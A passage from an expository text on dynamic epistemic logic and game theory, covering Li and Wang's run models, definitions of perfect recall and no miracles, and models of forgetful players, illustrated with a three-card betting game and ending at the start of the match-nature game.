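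What the players learn also depends on who sees the move. Under the earlier rule that a bet requires a 2 or a 3, suppose Cath knows that Ann has moved but does not see which move she made. The observation model then links "bet" and "pass" for Cath only. After the bet in 321, Bob still knows the deal, but Cath considers four situations possible, since Ann may have bet or passed in either 321 or 231. If Ann passed, Bob has learned nothing, so Cath does not know whether Bob knows the deal. She does know that if Ann bet, Bob knows it.

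Hiding the move from Cath also changes what Ann knows. When everyone saw the bet, Ann knew that one of the others had worked out the deal. Now she knows that Cath has not, even if Cath has the 2, because Cath did not see the bet and so cannot exclude 132. Ann therefore considers it possible that nobody has worked out the deal.

This example depends on Bob moving next in either case. If a pass ended the game, Cath would know from the rules whether it was Bob's turn or the game was over. Under the game-information condition, she could then distinguish the two moves, so she would learn what Ann did even if she looked away.

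Van Ditmarsch and colleagues also describe a player who shows a card to one opponent while the other watches without seeing its face. In the three-card game, suppose Ann shows Bob her 3 instead of betting. The model treats "show 1", "show 2" and "show 3" as different moves, each available only to a player holding that card, and Cath cannot tell them apart. As after a public bet, Cath does not know the deal but knows that Bob does. Unlike after a bet, Ann also knows that Bob knows the deal, because he can work it out whichever card he holds. It is therefore common knowledge among all three that Bob knows the deal.

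### From one move to whole plays

The result of an update is another epistemic model, so the next move can update it again. Suppose Bob now has the same choice Ann had. He may always pass but may bet only with a 2 or a 3, and everyone sees his move. If he bets after Ann has bet, only the deals 321 and 231 remain. Ann can now rule out 312, so she knows the deal as well. Cath is now the only player who does not know the deal, and this is common knowledge. If Bob passes instead, all four deals remain and Ann learns nothing about the cards.

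A situation now contains a deal and the moves so far, as in (321, Ann bets, Bob bets). When everyone sees the moves, there are six situations before play starts, ten after Ann's move and sixteen after Bob's. Each set forms a layer. Li and Wang's run model consists of these layers, with an arrow from each situation to every situation that one more move can produce. The players' links only connect situations in the same layer, so players always know how many moves have been made.

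Two plays that reach the same game state remain separate situations in the run model, because players may know different things after them. The model can therefore also handle games that loop. When play returns to a pair of states that player 2 once could not tell apart, the second visit belongs to a later layer, and the update determines whether player 2 still cannot tell them apart. The run model of such a game has infinitely many layers. Li and Wang leave open whether the pattern of links must eventually repeat, which would allow a finite description. In dynamic epistemic logic generally, the pattern does not have to repeat.

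Van Benthem and Liu also build a tree by repeatedly applying one action model. They point out that a fixed precondition is a drawback in the muddy children puzzle, where the parent announces only once, at the beginning, that at least one child is dirty. Because this remains true, the precondition would allow the announcement again at every later stage. Li and Wang's version avoids this problem because the game state can record that the parent has spoken, and the rules can then make the announcement unavailable.

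### What the update cannot yet represent

Using the rules in place of preconditions also has a drawback. A precondition can depend on what someone knows, as when the children truthfully say that they do not know, but in Li and Wang's version the available moves depend only on the game state. Suppose a rule allowed Bob to call "I know the deal" only if he did know it. In the basic betting game, the modeller could work out in advance which states Bob would know the deal in and make the call available only in those. This no longer works if Bob may have glimpsed a card, because he could then either know or not know the deal in the same state.

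Players in the model can lack knowledge but cannot hold false beliefs, because each player's links form an equivalence relation. *Logics for Epistemic Actions* (Baltag, Moss and Solecki 2022) drops this requirement, partly to represent cheating in games. Suppose Cath mistakes Ann's bet for a pass. She should then wrongly believe that Bob does not know the deal. To represent this, Cath must consider only a pass possible when Ann has bet. Her link from the bet to the pass then runs one way, which an equivalence relation does not allow.

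One-way links can produce strange results later. In another scenario from Baltag and colleagues' 1999 report, C falls asleep while A and B tell each other that they do not know whether they are dirty. C wakes up suspecting nothing. If A and B then announce that they do know, their announcement is impossible in every situation C had considered, and the model leaves her with no possibilities. A real child would suspect that the others had talked, but the update includes no way to revise a mistaken belief.

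A more common difficulty is uncertainty about what another player observed, as with the secret peek at a drawn card. Suppose neither Ann nor Bob knows whether Cath was looking when Ann bet. Li and Wang's observation model cannot represent this, because that model is the same in every situation. A modeller could make Cath's attention part of the game state and specify in the rules that she learns of Ann's move only when she is attentive, but this would put a fact about a player into the rules.

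The original product update can represent such cases, and logicians still use it for them. *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) includes a textbook example in which Anne may or may not have read a letter. But the right events can be difficult to write down. In a scenario from Baltag and colleagues, C wakes up and suspects, as everyone can see, that A and B have just told each other whether they know they are dirty. The final model, which took several attempts, has five events rather than just one with the conversation and one without. It needs the extra events because what A and B could truthfully have said depends on who is dirty, which C does not know.

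Li and Wang suggest repairing this with copies of moves, as for the secret peek, and a function that assigns each copy to the move it represents. The betting game needs four copies: a bet that Cath sees, a bet that she misses, a pass that she sees and a pass that she misses. Cath cannot tell the missed bet from the missed pass. Ann and Bob can tell a bet from a pass, but they cannot tell whether Cath saw it. Both copies of the bet are legal only when Ann holds a 2 or a 3.

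Suppose the deal is 321 again and Ann bets while Cath is looking away. Bob considers two situations possible, one in which Cath saw the bet and one in which she missed it. He knows the deal because it is the same in both. Cath knows that he knows the deal if she saw the bet, but not if she missed it, because then she cannot rule out that Ann passed. Bob therefore knows the deal but does not know whether Cath knows that he does.

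## What perfect recall requires and why it is assumed

In the betting game, the memory condition in the product update ensures that a deal Bob has ruled out stays ruled out. Game theorists placed a similar requirement on information sets long before the product update existed. Both requirements are called "perfect recall", but they differ slightly.

### The definition in game theory

Under perfect recall, every path to one of a player's information sets passes through the same earlier information sets of that player in the same order, and the player makes the same move at each. Suppose a poker player calls or raises in the first round of betting and has to act again in the second. If one of the player's second-round information sets contains a node that follows a call and a node that follows a raise, the player has forgotten what they did and doesn't have perfect recall. Schlegel and Sun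 (2025) define perfect recall this way in *Conditional Recall*, following a standard textbook.

Kuhn's original condition is instead about strategies. Whenever a player's strategy leaves one node of an information set reachable, it must leave every node of that set reachable, given suitable moves by the others. The forgetful poker player fails this condition too, because a strategy of raising first can reach the node after a raise but never the node after a call. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, proved that Kuhn's condition and two later definitions are equivalent, even in games that never end. They add another equivalent condition: if some play contains two choices by the same player, every play that contains the later choice also contains the earlier one, so a player's choices branch like a tree.

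Ritzberger, in *Recall in extensive form games*, had earlier split perfect recall into three properties, none of which follows from the other two:

- Players never forget what they did. Alice, who cannot remember whether she locked her door, lacks this property.
- Players never forget what they knew. Someone who looks at a card and later cannot say which card it was lacks this one.
- Past, present and future have an unambiguous meaning for each player, so that a player's information sets come in a definite order.

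The requirement of a definite order can fail without anyone forgetting anything. Suppose a firm counts as one player, and two of its clerks each approve or reject an application. A coin toss decides who goes first, and neither clerk knows whether the other has acted. One clerk's information set comes before the other's in some plays and after it in others, so the firm lacks perfect recall. In an earlier paper, *Perfect Recall*, Ritzberger concluded that perfect recall does not necessarily follow from rationality, because rationality does not guarantee such an order. Ritzberger thought one can argue that perfect recall does follow where the order exists.

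A player's information sets can satisfy perfect recall even if the player's memory is imperfect. Battigalli and Generoso proved that the sets satisfy it if the player remembers every message and every move, or if the rules keep reminding the player of everything the player has learned so far, as a complete log of the moves does in chess.

### The same idea in logic

Write [a]p for "p is true after move a". van Benthem and Liu express perfect recall as

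Kᵢ[a]p → [a]Kᵢp.

Perfect recall requires that if a player knows an action *a* will make *p* true, then the player knows *p* after *a*. Not everyone satisfies this condition. For example, a person may know that drinking will make them boring, yet not know that they are boring after they drink.

The formula corresponds to a condition on the links. Suppose move a leads from s to t, and after it the player cannot tell t from u. Then there must be a situation v that the player could not tell from s, and move a must lead from v to u.

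To see that the condition guarantees the formula, suppose the player knows in s that a will make p true. By the condition, any u linked to t results from doing a in some v linked to s, so p is true in u, and the player knows p in t. Now suppose the condition fails for some s, t and u. Let p be true in exactly the situations that a can produce from the situations linked to s. Then the player knows in s that a will make p true, but p is false in u, so the player does not know p in t and the formula fails.

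This version is too strong when players cannot see one another's moves. In the two-move game with the face-down slip, player 2 knows before play starts that d will win after a. Player 1 then plays a, and player 2 does not know that d wins. The formula is false, but player 2 has forgotten nothing. The trouble is that player 2's new uncertainty involves a different move, b. Li and Wang therefore allow the move from v to u to be any move that the player cannot tell from a. Their axiom is equivalent to this:

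If Kᵢ[b]p for every move b with a ↔ᵢ b, then [a]Kᵢp.

Since a ↔ᵢ a, the moves in question include a itself. Player 2 knows that d will win after a but not that it will win after b, so the corrected formula does not imply that player 2 will know that d wins. Van Benthem and Liu also describe a correction in words, by which Kᵢ[a]p implies [b]Kᵢp for some move b that the player cannot tell from a. This version fails in the same game, because after either move, player 2 does not know that d wins. Their formal law for the product update has the correct form.

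Neither the logical condition nor the game-theoretic one implies the other. A blindfolded player presses one of two buttons, without knowing which, and later has to move again. This player can satisfy Li and Wang's condition, because the player never could tell the two moves apart, but lacks perfect recall in the game-theoretic sense, because the two nodes have different moves in their lists. Another player might notice an opponent's discard and forget it before their own next turn. This violates the logical condition, which covers every stage of the game, but not the game-theoretic definition, which compares only the information sets at which the player moves.

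### No miracles

Two situations are linked when a player cannot tell them apart. Perfect recall excludes links that appear without explanation, and another condition, no miracles, excludes the unexplained disappearance of links. Under no miracles, a link survives the next move unless the player can tell the moves apart or the rules give different information afterwards. Li and Wang paraphrase this condition roughly as "if I know it now, then I knew it would hold before the action".

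The product update guarantees both conditions, but neither implies the other. Two small games show this.

In one example, player 1 plays a or b face down. Player 2 cannot tell the moves apart and receives the same game information after each, but the modeller draws no uncertainty link for player 2 between the two resulting states. In the model, player 2 therefore knows which move was made. Perfect recall holds because player 2 has no uncertainty that needs an earlier source, but the no-miracles condition fails because player 2 gained this knowledge without any information that distinguishes the moves.

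In the other, player 1 plays a or b in full view and then makes a further move, "wait", also in full view. The modeller draws no link for player 2 after the first move but draws one after the wait. Perfect recall fails because player 2 knew which move player 1 had made and has now forgotten it. No miracles holds because it requires links only between the results of situations that player 2 could not tell apart, and player 2 could tell these two apart before the wait.

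No miracles is much weaker than the similarly named "no learning". Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi define no learning in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time* as a mirror image of perfect recall, under which a player who considers some course of play possible now will always consider it possible. Bob violates no learning as soon as Ann's bet lets him rule out a deal, but he still satisfies no miracles because the bet and the rule about who may make it explain what he learned.

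### Counting the moves

Li and Wang's model is synchronous, which means that players always know how many moves have taken place. Halpern points out in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* that combining synchrony with perfect recall is convenient because players then only rule out possibilities as the game goes on. If a player considers a course of play possible after five moves, they must also have considered it possible after four.

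Van Benthem and Liu's version of perfect recall for trees implies synchrony by itself. If a player cannot tell two sequences of moves apart, the condition implies that the player still cannot tell them apart when the last move is removed from each. Repeating this step eventually empties one sequence. The other must become empty at the same time, since otherwise the condition would require removing a move from the empty sequence.

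The game-theoretic definition of perfect recall does not require players to count other people's moves. In the committee example, Dave cannot tell whether his turn came after one move or by the longer route through Bob and Chloe, which takes three moves if they vote in turn. He still has perfect recall by this definition, because he has made no moves and passed through no earlier information sets of his own.

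Bonanno's *A characterization of von Neumann games in terms of memory* examines when one can extend such a player's information sets from the player's own turns to the whole tree, so that at every node the player remembers what they knew at earlier nodes. This is possible exactly when two conditions hold. Players must remember, at their own turns, what they knew at their earlier turns, and any two nodes in the same information set must have the same number of nodes before them. The committee meets only the first condition. On the longer route, Dave would have to remember what he knew while Chloe was voting. On the shorter route, the only earlier point is the opening of the meeting, so he would have to be unable to tell Chloe's turn from the opening. But he could tell them apart, because at Chloe's turn he would remember an earlier point, and nothing comes before the opening.

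Computer scientists use a more permissive definition of perfect recall. Halpern and colleagues list the information states a player has gone through, leaving out consecutive repetitions. A player whose information goes l, l, l′, l, l has the history l, l′, l. The player has perfect recall if this history is the same at any two points the player cannot tell apart. Dave passes this test because on both routes he first waits and then has to choose.

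Dropping synchrony makes the logic harder. In a synchronous model with perfect recall, if a player knows that p will be true at the next step, then at the next step the player knows p. Without synchrony, this can fail. Suppose a bell rings at the first move and the player hears nothing after that. Before the first move, the player knows that exactly one move will have taken place at the next step. Once the bell has rung, the player cannot tell whether there has been one move or several, so no longer knows this. A weaker principle still holds: if a player knows that something will always be true, the player will always know it. An early draft of a textbook conjectured that this principle was the only one needed beyond the usual axioms of knowledge and time, but van der Meyden showed in 1994 that it is not enough. Halpern and colleagues use a more complicated axiom instead.

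### Why the product update cannot produce a forgetful player

Van Benthem and Liu worked out exactly which trees a modeller can generate by starting from an initial model M and repeating the original product update with a single action model A, which records who can tell which moves apart. They are the trees that satisfy three conditions:

- Perfect recall: if a player cannot tell the sequence X followed by a from the sequence Y, then Y ends in some move b, and the player could not tell X from Y without its last move.
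- Uniform no learning: if a player ever confuses a sequence ending in a with one ending in b, then whenever the player cannot tell U from V, the player also cannot tell U followed by a from V followed by b, provided both sequences exist.
- Whether a move is available depends only on the basic facts and on what the players know, including what they know about one another.

One half of the proof checks that the update satisfies these conditions. The other half starts with any tree that satisfies them and builds M and A from it. M consists of the tree's starting points, with their links. A consists of all the moves in the tree, with two moves linked for a player if the player ever confuses sequences that end in them. The proof then compares the links in the original tree with those the update generates, working from shorter sequences to longer ones. Perfect recall ensures that the update reproduces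 every original link, and uniform no learning ensures that it adds no others.

The theorem shows that no choice of M and A can produce a player who forgets. A modeller can make players ignorant at the start, or unable to see most of the moves, but they will still keep every distinction they have made, because the update gives the past the same weight as the new event. To model a player who remembers only the last few moves, the modeller must change the update itself.

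A similar but slightly looser result holds for Li and Wang's update. Their run models satisfy perfect recall, no miracles and four conditions that come from the rules, such as players knowing their own available moves. Conversely, for any model that satisfies all six conditions, the update generates a model in which the same formulas of their logic are true, though the two models need not have the same structure.

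### Knowledge that does not last

A player with perfect recall can still lose knowledge. In the three-card game, before Ann moves, Cath knows that Bob does not know the deal. Ann then bets with everyone watching, and Bob works out the deal. Cath no longer knows that Bob does not know the deal, because it is no longer true.

Cath has not forgotten anything. The formula Kᵢ[a]p → [a]Kᵢp concerns what a player knows before a move about the situation after it. Cath knew in advance that Bob would know the deal if Ann bet, and perfect recall preserves that knowledge. She never knew that he would still be ignorant after a bet, so the formula does not require her to know it afterward.

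Players can also lose knowledge of plain facts when those facts change. In the swapping game, player 1 knows "I hold A" until the swap makes it false. Afterwards, the player still knows that they held A before the swap.

### Why game theorists assume it

A player can randomise by using a mixed strategy, which means drawing a complete plan at random before the game and then following it, or a behavioural strategy, which means randomising separately at each information set. Kuhn proved that the two are equivalent under perfect recall, meaning that for every strategy of one kind there is a strategy of the other kind that gives every outcome the same probability, whatever the other players do.

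An example shows why memory matters. Ann hides a coin in the left or right drawer. Later she writes "left" or "right" on a note to a friend who will collect the coin. A thief, who does not see the note, will open one drawer. Ann wants the note to be correct and the thief to have no better than an even chance of finding the coin.

Suppose Ann has forgotten where she put the coin by the time she writes the note. She can still do what she wants with a mixed strategy. She chooses beforehand, with equal probability, between the plans "hide it on the left and write left" and "hide it on the right and write right". The note is always correct, and the thief succeeds half the time.

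With a behavioural strategy, Ann hides the coin on the left with probability p and writes "left" with probability q. The note is correct with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If p is one half, this probability is also one half, whatever q is. The note is certain to be correct only if p and q are both 1 or both 0, and then a thief who knows her strategy knows where to look. So no behavioural strategy guarantees a correct note while leaving such a thief uncertain where the coin is.

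If Ann remembers where she put the coin, she has two information sets instead of one when she writes the note. She can hide the coin at random and then write down the truth, so the behavioural strategy does as well as the mixed one. If she forgets, a mixed strategy can achieve the same result only because the plan she drew specifies what to write. The thesis *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* generalises this observation to the claim that mixed strategies contain a type of information that behavioural strategies lack.

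The theorem also simplifies computation. A player with ten information sets and two moves at each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete plans. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each plan, whereas a behavioural strategy needs only ten numbers, one for each information set. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that, for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, an algorithm can find a strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff in time polynomial in the size of the tree if the players have perfect recall. Without perfect recall, even deciding whether a player can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

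Perfect recall also makes plans dependable. Van Benthem and Liu show that if a player with perfect recall knows that a plan will achieve p, the player will know partway through that the rest of the plan achieves p, and will know p once the plan is complete. Suppose someone knows that a safe opens if they turn the dial left and then right. After turning it left, they still know that turning it right will open the safe. A forgetful person might not know which turn comes next. The result requires the player to recognise the moves in the plan, and any "if" in the plan must refer to something the player knows.

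Some theorists go further and treat perfect recall as part of rationality. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger call it "mandatory" because, they argue, a game without it does not properly represent rational behaviour. This seems too strong, given Ritzberger's own earlier conclusion. The firm with two clerks lacks perfect recall, but neither the firm nor either clerk is irrational.

### People who forget the bidding

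Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, call perfect recall an unreasonable assumption in practice. They give the example of bridge, where most people in the middle of a game cannot remember the complete bidding and every card played, even though this information can be highly relevant. They do not expect most people to have perfect recall in any game even modestly longer than the two- or three-move examples in game theory papers.

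This is hard to dispute as a description of people, but it counts against some uses of the assumption more than others. If a bridge website displays the bidding and all the cards played so far, players don't need to remember them, and perfect recall may be a good description even of forgetful players. At a table with no record, perfect recall describes what a player could know by making full use of what they had seen. It is still useful there for separating what players don't know because of the rules from what they don't know because they forgot. It becomes misleading when a modeller uses it to predict what ordinary players will do late in a long game.

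Dropping the assumption of perfect recall, however, creates problems. Sequential equilibrium, a standard account of optimal play at every point players might reach, was originally defined only for games with perfect recall. Halpern and Pass found that applying the definition unchanged to forgetful players gives results they consider inappropriate, so they redefined it. Forgetful players can also have reason to abandon a plan that was the best available when they made it.

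Schlegel and Sun take nearly the opposite view of people. They think perfect recall suits human players, because people cannot choose what to forget, but may be too restrictive for artificial ones. In one of their examples, a buyer wants to inspect a secret before paying for it. A human buyer who has seen the secret has no reason to pay. The buyer could instead send a language model to inspect it, on secure hardware that is guaranteed to delete what the model has learned if there is no sale. The seller can then safely reveal the secret. This does not really conflict with the point about bridge, because people who forget a great deal still cannot credibly promise to forget.

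### Forgetting inside nested statements

Even a logic designed for players with perfect recall can model them as forgetting. Alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL*, describes what players can achieve. In it, the formula ⟨⟨g⟩⟩◇win means that player g has a strategy that eventually makes "win" true, whatever the others do.

Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici illustrate the problem with a shell game in *ATL∗ With Truly Perfect Recall*. A shuffler puts a ball in one of two open shells while a guesser watches. The shuffler then turns both shells over without moving them, and the guesser picks one. The guesser can win by remembering where the ball went. Accordingly, ⟨⟨g⟩⟩◇win is true at the start under the standard semantics.

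But the following formula, in which s is the shuffler, is also true at the start:

⟨⟨s⟩⟩◇¬⟨⟨g⟩⟩◇win

It means that, whatever the guesser does, the shuffler can bring about a situation in which the guesser has no winning strategy, even though the guesser can win whatever the shuffler does.

The contradiction arises because the standard semantics evaluates the inner statement, that the guesser can win once the shells are closed, as if a new game began at that moment, ignoring what the guesser saw just before. The two closed positions look the same, so a strategy has to pick the same shell in both, and neither shell wins in both. *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, a longer paper by the same three researchers, traces this feature to older logics of computer programs, which assume that the future depends only on the current state, a sensible assumption for many programs but not for players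 who remember.

Bulling and colleagues propose to evaluate every statement at a point in a particular play, taking into account everything that has happened so far. A strategy must succeed in every play whose past the player could not distinguish from the actual past. They call this approach "truly perfect recall". Once the guesser has seen the ball go under the left shell, only plays with the ball on the left remain, and picking the left shell wins in all of them, so the troublesome formula is false.

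The repair makes no difference when players have perfect information, because remembering the past would add nothing to what they already see. It also makes no difference if "can win" means only that some strategy would succeed from the actual position, whether or not the player could know this. It does matter under the more common reading, which requires the player to have a strategy that works in every situation the player considers possible. Bulling and colleagues show that the two versions then differ in which statements are always true and in what they can express. Checking whether a system satisfies a formula also becomes harder under the new version.

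Nested statements of this kind are common in practice. One example is a voter who wants to prevent a coercer from ever being able to punish people for voting the wrong way. Whether the voter succeeds may depend on what the coercer remembers seeing. Li and Wang's logic has no operator for what players can achieve, but its nested statements about moves and knowledge do not have this fault, because every situation in a run model includes the moves that led to it.

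## Players with limited memory

The product update cannot produce a player who forgets, so modelling one requires changing the memory condition. Li and Wang list updates without perfect recall among the possible extensions of their framework. Liu (2004), in *Dynamic Variations*, begins with an example in which a woman and a man who have applied for the same research grant meet one morning. She asks whether he is a candidate, and he says yes. When they meet again that afternoon, she asks him the same question. His first answer had ruled out for her the possibility that he was not a candidate, but by the afternoon she considered it possible again.

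### Remembering only the last event

The most extreme case is the memory-free player of van Benthem and Liu, who retains only the latest event. Two sequences of moves look the same to this player exactly when their last moves look the same. The characteristic axiom, in its knowledge form, is

⟨a⟩Kᵢp → U[a]p.

Here ⟨a⟩Kᵢp means that move a is available and player i will know p after it. U means "in every situation in the model". According to the axiom, a memory-free player knows p after a only if p is true wherever a has just occurred.

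To prove this, suppose event a leads from s to t, and the player knows p in t. Take any other point u in the game from which a leads to v. The last event is the same in t and v, so the player cannot tell them apart, and p must also be true in v.

A player without memory knows very little. In the betting game, Ann may bet only with a 2 or a 3. After she bets, a memory-free Bob knows that she does not hold the 1, because that is true after every bet she could make. But he does not know that he holds the 2, because he received his card before the bet and Ann can also bet when he holds the 1 or the 3. He also may not know how many moves have been made, since the same event can occur early or late in a game.

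Limited memory affects which plans a player can follow. In one of van Benthem and Liu's games, an opponent plays *a*, and the memory-free player can stop or continue. If she continues, the opponent can play *a* again. Stopping after the first *a* is bad for her, and stopping after the second is good. She cannot follow the plan "stop only after two *a*'s" because she cannot tell her two turns apart.

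A memory-free player can still do well in some games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting is better for each player in any single round, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The strategy Tit-for-Tat copies the opponent's last move and needs no other memory, yet it beat much more sophisticated computer programs in Robert Axelrod's experiments.

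### Why deleting the memory condition is not enough

The obvious way to model a memory-free player, deleting the memory condition from the product update so that only the latest events matter, does not work. Van Benthem and Liu originally thought it would, until Josh Snyder pointed out a problem. *Diversity of Agents and their Interaction* (Liu 2007) gives a simple example, in which a memory-free player does not know whether p is true. Someone truthfully announces p, and then an idle event occurs, which could have occurred anywhere and changes nothing. The player now remembers only the idle event and should be unsure about p again. But the player still knows p, because the update deleted every situation in which p was false, since nobody could have truthfully announced p there.

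Snyder's solution keeps every combination of a situation and an event, including the impossible ones. An event then cuts the links between situations where it was possible and situations where it was not, and a later event can restore them. *Diversity of Agents* (Liu 2006) shows the same effect with two announcements. The player knows p but not q. Announcing q cuts the link between the situation where q is true and the one where it is false. When p is announced next, the link returns because p is true in both situations, and the player no longer knows q.

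Liu's own solution adds a "copy" event that carries every old situation forward unchanged, so it is still in the model when the player forgets. Both methods make the model larger. In the example with the idle event, Liu's version grows from two situations to six in two steps.

### Remembering the last few events

Between these extremes are players who remember a fixed number of recent events. Their knowledge is harder to compute, because the links before a move do not determine the links after it. Suppose a player remembers the last two events, and compare three plays:

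- x, x, a
- y, x, a
- x, y, a

Before a, the player can tell all three apart. Afterwards, the first two look the same, because both end in x, a, but the third still looks different. The same event has erased one distinction and preserved another. An update for this player therefore has to consult the earlier events themselves, and Liu's rule compares the most recent ones position by position. (Liu counts the events before the latest one, so a "0-memory" player is memory-free.)

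People sometimes remember older events and forget more recent ones. Liu suggests that when new information arrives, a player might discard old information according to a priority order rather than by its age.

### Memory correspondences

Battigalli and Generoso describe a player's memory without reference to any particular game. The player takes in a stream of items, such as messages and the player's own moves. A memory correspondence assigns to each stream the set of streams that the player cannot rule out, given what the player remembers.

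Suppose an opponent bets, passes and bets again. If 1 stands for a bet and 0 for a pass, the stream is 101. The table shows what players with different memories cannot rule out.

| Memory | What the player retains | Streams left open after 101 | Equivalence relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Everything | 101 | Yes |
| Bounded, one item | The last item and the number of items | 001, 011, 101, 111 | Yes |
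| Statistical | How often each item occurred | 011, 101, 110 | Yes |
| Approximate | The stream, with at most one item wrong | 001, 100, 101, 111 | No |

Battigalli and Generoso define approximate memory for any measure of distance between streams. The distance used in the table is the number of places in which two streams of equal length differ. Battigalli and Generoso also consider a bounded player who forgets how many items there were and would therefore also consider the shorter streams 1, 01 and 11 possible. A player with "range memory" remembers only which items occurred, so he or she cannot rule out any of the eight streams of up to three items that contain both a 0 and a 1. A player with "emotional memory" remembers the items that had some emotional significance.

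Most of these memories yield an equivalence relation because the player keeps some summary of the stream, such as its last item or the number of bets, and confuses exactly those streams that have the same summary. Approximate memory has no such summary. A player can confuse 101 with 001, and 001 with 011, without confusing 101 with 011, which differ in two places.

Positive introspection then fails, as it did with the paint samples. After 101, the player knows that the stream was not 011 but does not know that they know it. Negative introspection fails too. After 001, the player does not know that the stream was not 011. They also do not know that they lack this knowledge, because they cannot rule out 101, after which they would have it.

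A more serious failure, which Battigalli and Generoso call information distortion, is when a player rules out what actually happened. A player who has observed 101 but remembers only 111 is wrongly certain that the opponent bet three times. The model then describes mistaken belief rather than knowledge. Ordinary information sets cannot represent this, because every play belongs to its own information set.

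When Battigalli and Generoso apply these correspondences to games, they require players to remember the latest message, because it shows which moves are available. If the items in the table are messages, this requirement excludes 110 from the statistical row and 100 from the approximate row. The remaining approximate memory still does not give an equivalence relation.

### When forgetting matters and when it does not

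Battigalli and Generoso prove that if a player's memory gives an equivalence relation, forgetting can merge information sets but never split them. If two plays bring the player exactly the same stream, even a player with perfect memory could not tell them apart. A forgetful player never rules out the actual stream, and so cannot rule out either play. Plays that the rules make indistinguishable therefore stay in the same information set, and forgetting may add others to it.

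A player with perfect memory would therefore know everything about the play that the forgetful player knows. This does not extend to facts about the player's own knowledge. For example, a forgetful player may know that they are unsure of the deal, but a player who remembers the deal cannot know this about themselves because it would be false. The reasoning assumes only that the player never rules out the actual stream, so the comparison also holds for approximate memory, but it does not hold for distortion.

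Their other result concerns what they call cumulative feedback, in which each new message repeats everything the player has learned and done so far. Different streams therefore end in different messages. The player remembers the latest message and can recover the whole stream from it, so the quality of the player's memory makes no difference.

The formal definition of cumulative feedback needs a small correction because it compares only streams of the same length. If a driver sees the same "you are at a crossing" sign at two successive exits, the feedback satisfies the definition, but the driver may still not know which exit this is. The reminders must therefore also show how many moves have passed. The player must also be able to take them in. Battigalli and Generoso acknowledge that cumulative messages can become complicated. A complete record is not much help to a player who doesn't have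 time to read it.

### Bob forgets the bet

Suppose the deal in the betting game is again 321 and everyone sees the moves. Ann and Cath have perfect recall, but Li and Wang's update now applies to Bob without the memory condition. When Ann bets, Bob works out the deal as before. He needs no memory for this, because he sees the bet, and the game information includes his own card.

Bob then passes, which he may do with any card, and it is Cath's turn. The latest event is now his own pass, and the rules tell him only that he holds the 2 and that Cath is next. Three situations fit:

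| Deal | Ann's move | Bob's move |
|---|---|---|
| 321 (actual) | Bet | Pass |
| 321 | Pass | Pass |
| 123 | Pass | Pass |

Bob no longer remembers that Ann bet. She could not have bet in 123, but she could have passed, so Bob now considers 123 possible and no longer knows the deal he had worked out. With perfect recall, he would consider only the first situation possible.

Now suppose that Ann's chips stay on the table. They are part of the game information after Bob's pass, and they rule out both situations in which Ann passed. The chips do not record the whole history, but they show Bob that Ann bet. Players in this model never forget the rules, so Bob also knows that Ann may not bet with a 1. From these two facts he can work out the deal again.

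Ann's option to pass matters. If she had to bet with a 2 or a 3 and had no legal move with the 1, the update would delete 123 at her turn. Bob would then know the deal for the rest of the game, however bad his memory was. This is the same problem with deleted situations, and a modeller could solve it by keeping copies of them.

A slightly better memory only delays the loss. If Bob remembers the last two events, he still knows after his own pass that Ann bet. But if Cath then passes too, he remembers only the two passes and again considers 123 possible.

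### What the others know about Bob

Van Benthem and Liu point out that when different kinds of player share a game tree, each player's kind becomes common knowledge. The axioms for a memory-free player hold everywhere in the tree, so no player considers it possible that those axioms fail.

Bob's forgetting removes one of Ann's uncertainties about him, although she learns nothing more about the cards. After the bet and the pass, she still cannot tell 321 from 312, so if Bob had perfect recall, she would not know whether he knew the deal. But if Bob is forgetful and there are no chips on the table, he does not know the deal in either case, and Ann knows that he does not.

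Cath's knowledge changes too. She knew after Ann's bet that Bob had worked out the deal, and she knows after his pass that he no longer knows it. His ignorance is common knowledge among all three players because, whatever card he holds, once he has passed he considers it possible that Ann passed with either of the other two cards.

All this assumes that the others know Bob is forgetful. If they do not, the model needs two linked copies of the game, one in which Bob is forgetful and one in which he has perfect recall. Van Benthem and Liu use such copies for a player who may or may not have seen an opponent's move. In the betting game, Ann's and Cath's links run between the copies, while Bob's stay within each copy.

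After the bet and the pass, Ann considers four situations possible, since the deal may be 321 or 312 and Bob may have perfect recall or be forgetful. He knows the deal in only one of them, so she is again unsure whether he knows it. Cath considers the deals 321 and 231 possible, also with either kind of Bob. In both deals, Bob knows the cards if and only if he remembers Ann's bet. Cath therefore knows that this condition holds, but she does not know whether he remembers the bet.

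Watching Bob's moves does not reveal which kind of player he is in Li and Wang's model, because the same moves are legal for both kinds. An observer who also makes assumptions about strategies can learn more. Van Benthem and Liu note that if an opponent responds differently to the same move at different stages, the opponent is not memory-free. This assumes that the opponent follows a fixed strategy, since a memory-free player who chooses at random could also respond differently. No finite number of moves can distinguish an opponent with perfect recall from one whose memory is limited but longer than the game so far.

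Some games end before the test is complete. In another of van Benthem and Liu's examples, player A plays b, and player E can answer with c, which continues the game, or d, which ends it. If E answers c, A can play b again. If E then answers d, A learns that E is not memory-free. But if E answers d the first time, A never finds out whether E would have responded to b the same way again.

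## What a forgetful player knows about their own plan

A player who has forgotten a card may still remember what they decided to do about it, and can sometimes work out the card from the decision. The models described so far leave this out because they cover what players have seen and done but not what they intend to do. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) examines two single-player games in which such intentions matter.

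### The match-nature game

In the match-nature game, as Halpern and Pass call it, Nature moves left or right with equal probability. The player sees the move and can stop or continue. A player who continues forgets Nature's move and then has to guess it. The payoffs are:

| | Stop | Continue and guess left | Continue and guess right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature moves left | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| Nature moves right | 2 | −2 | 4 |

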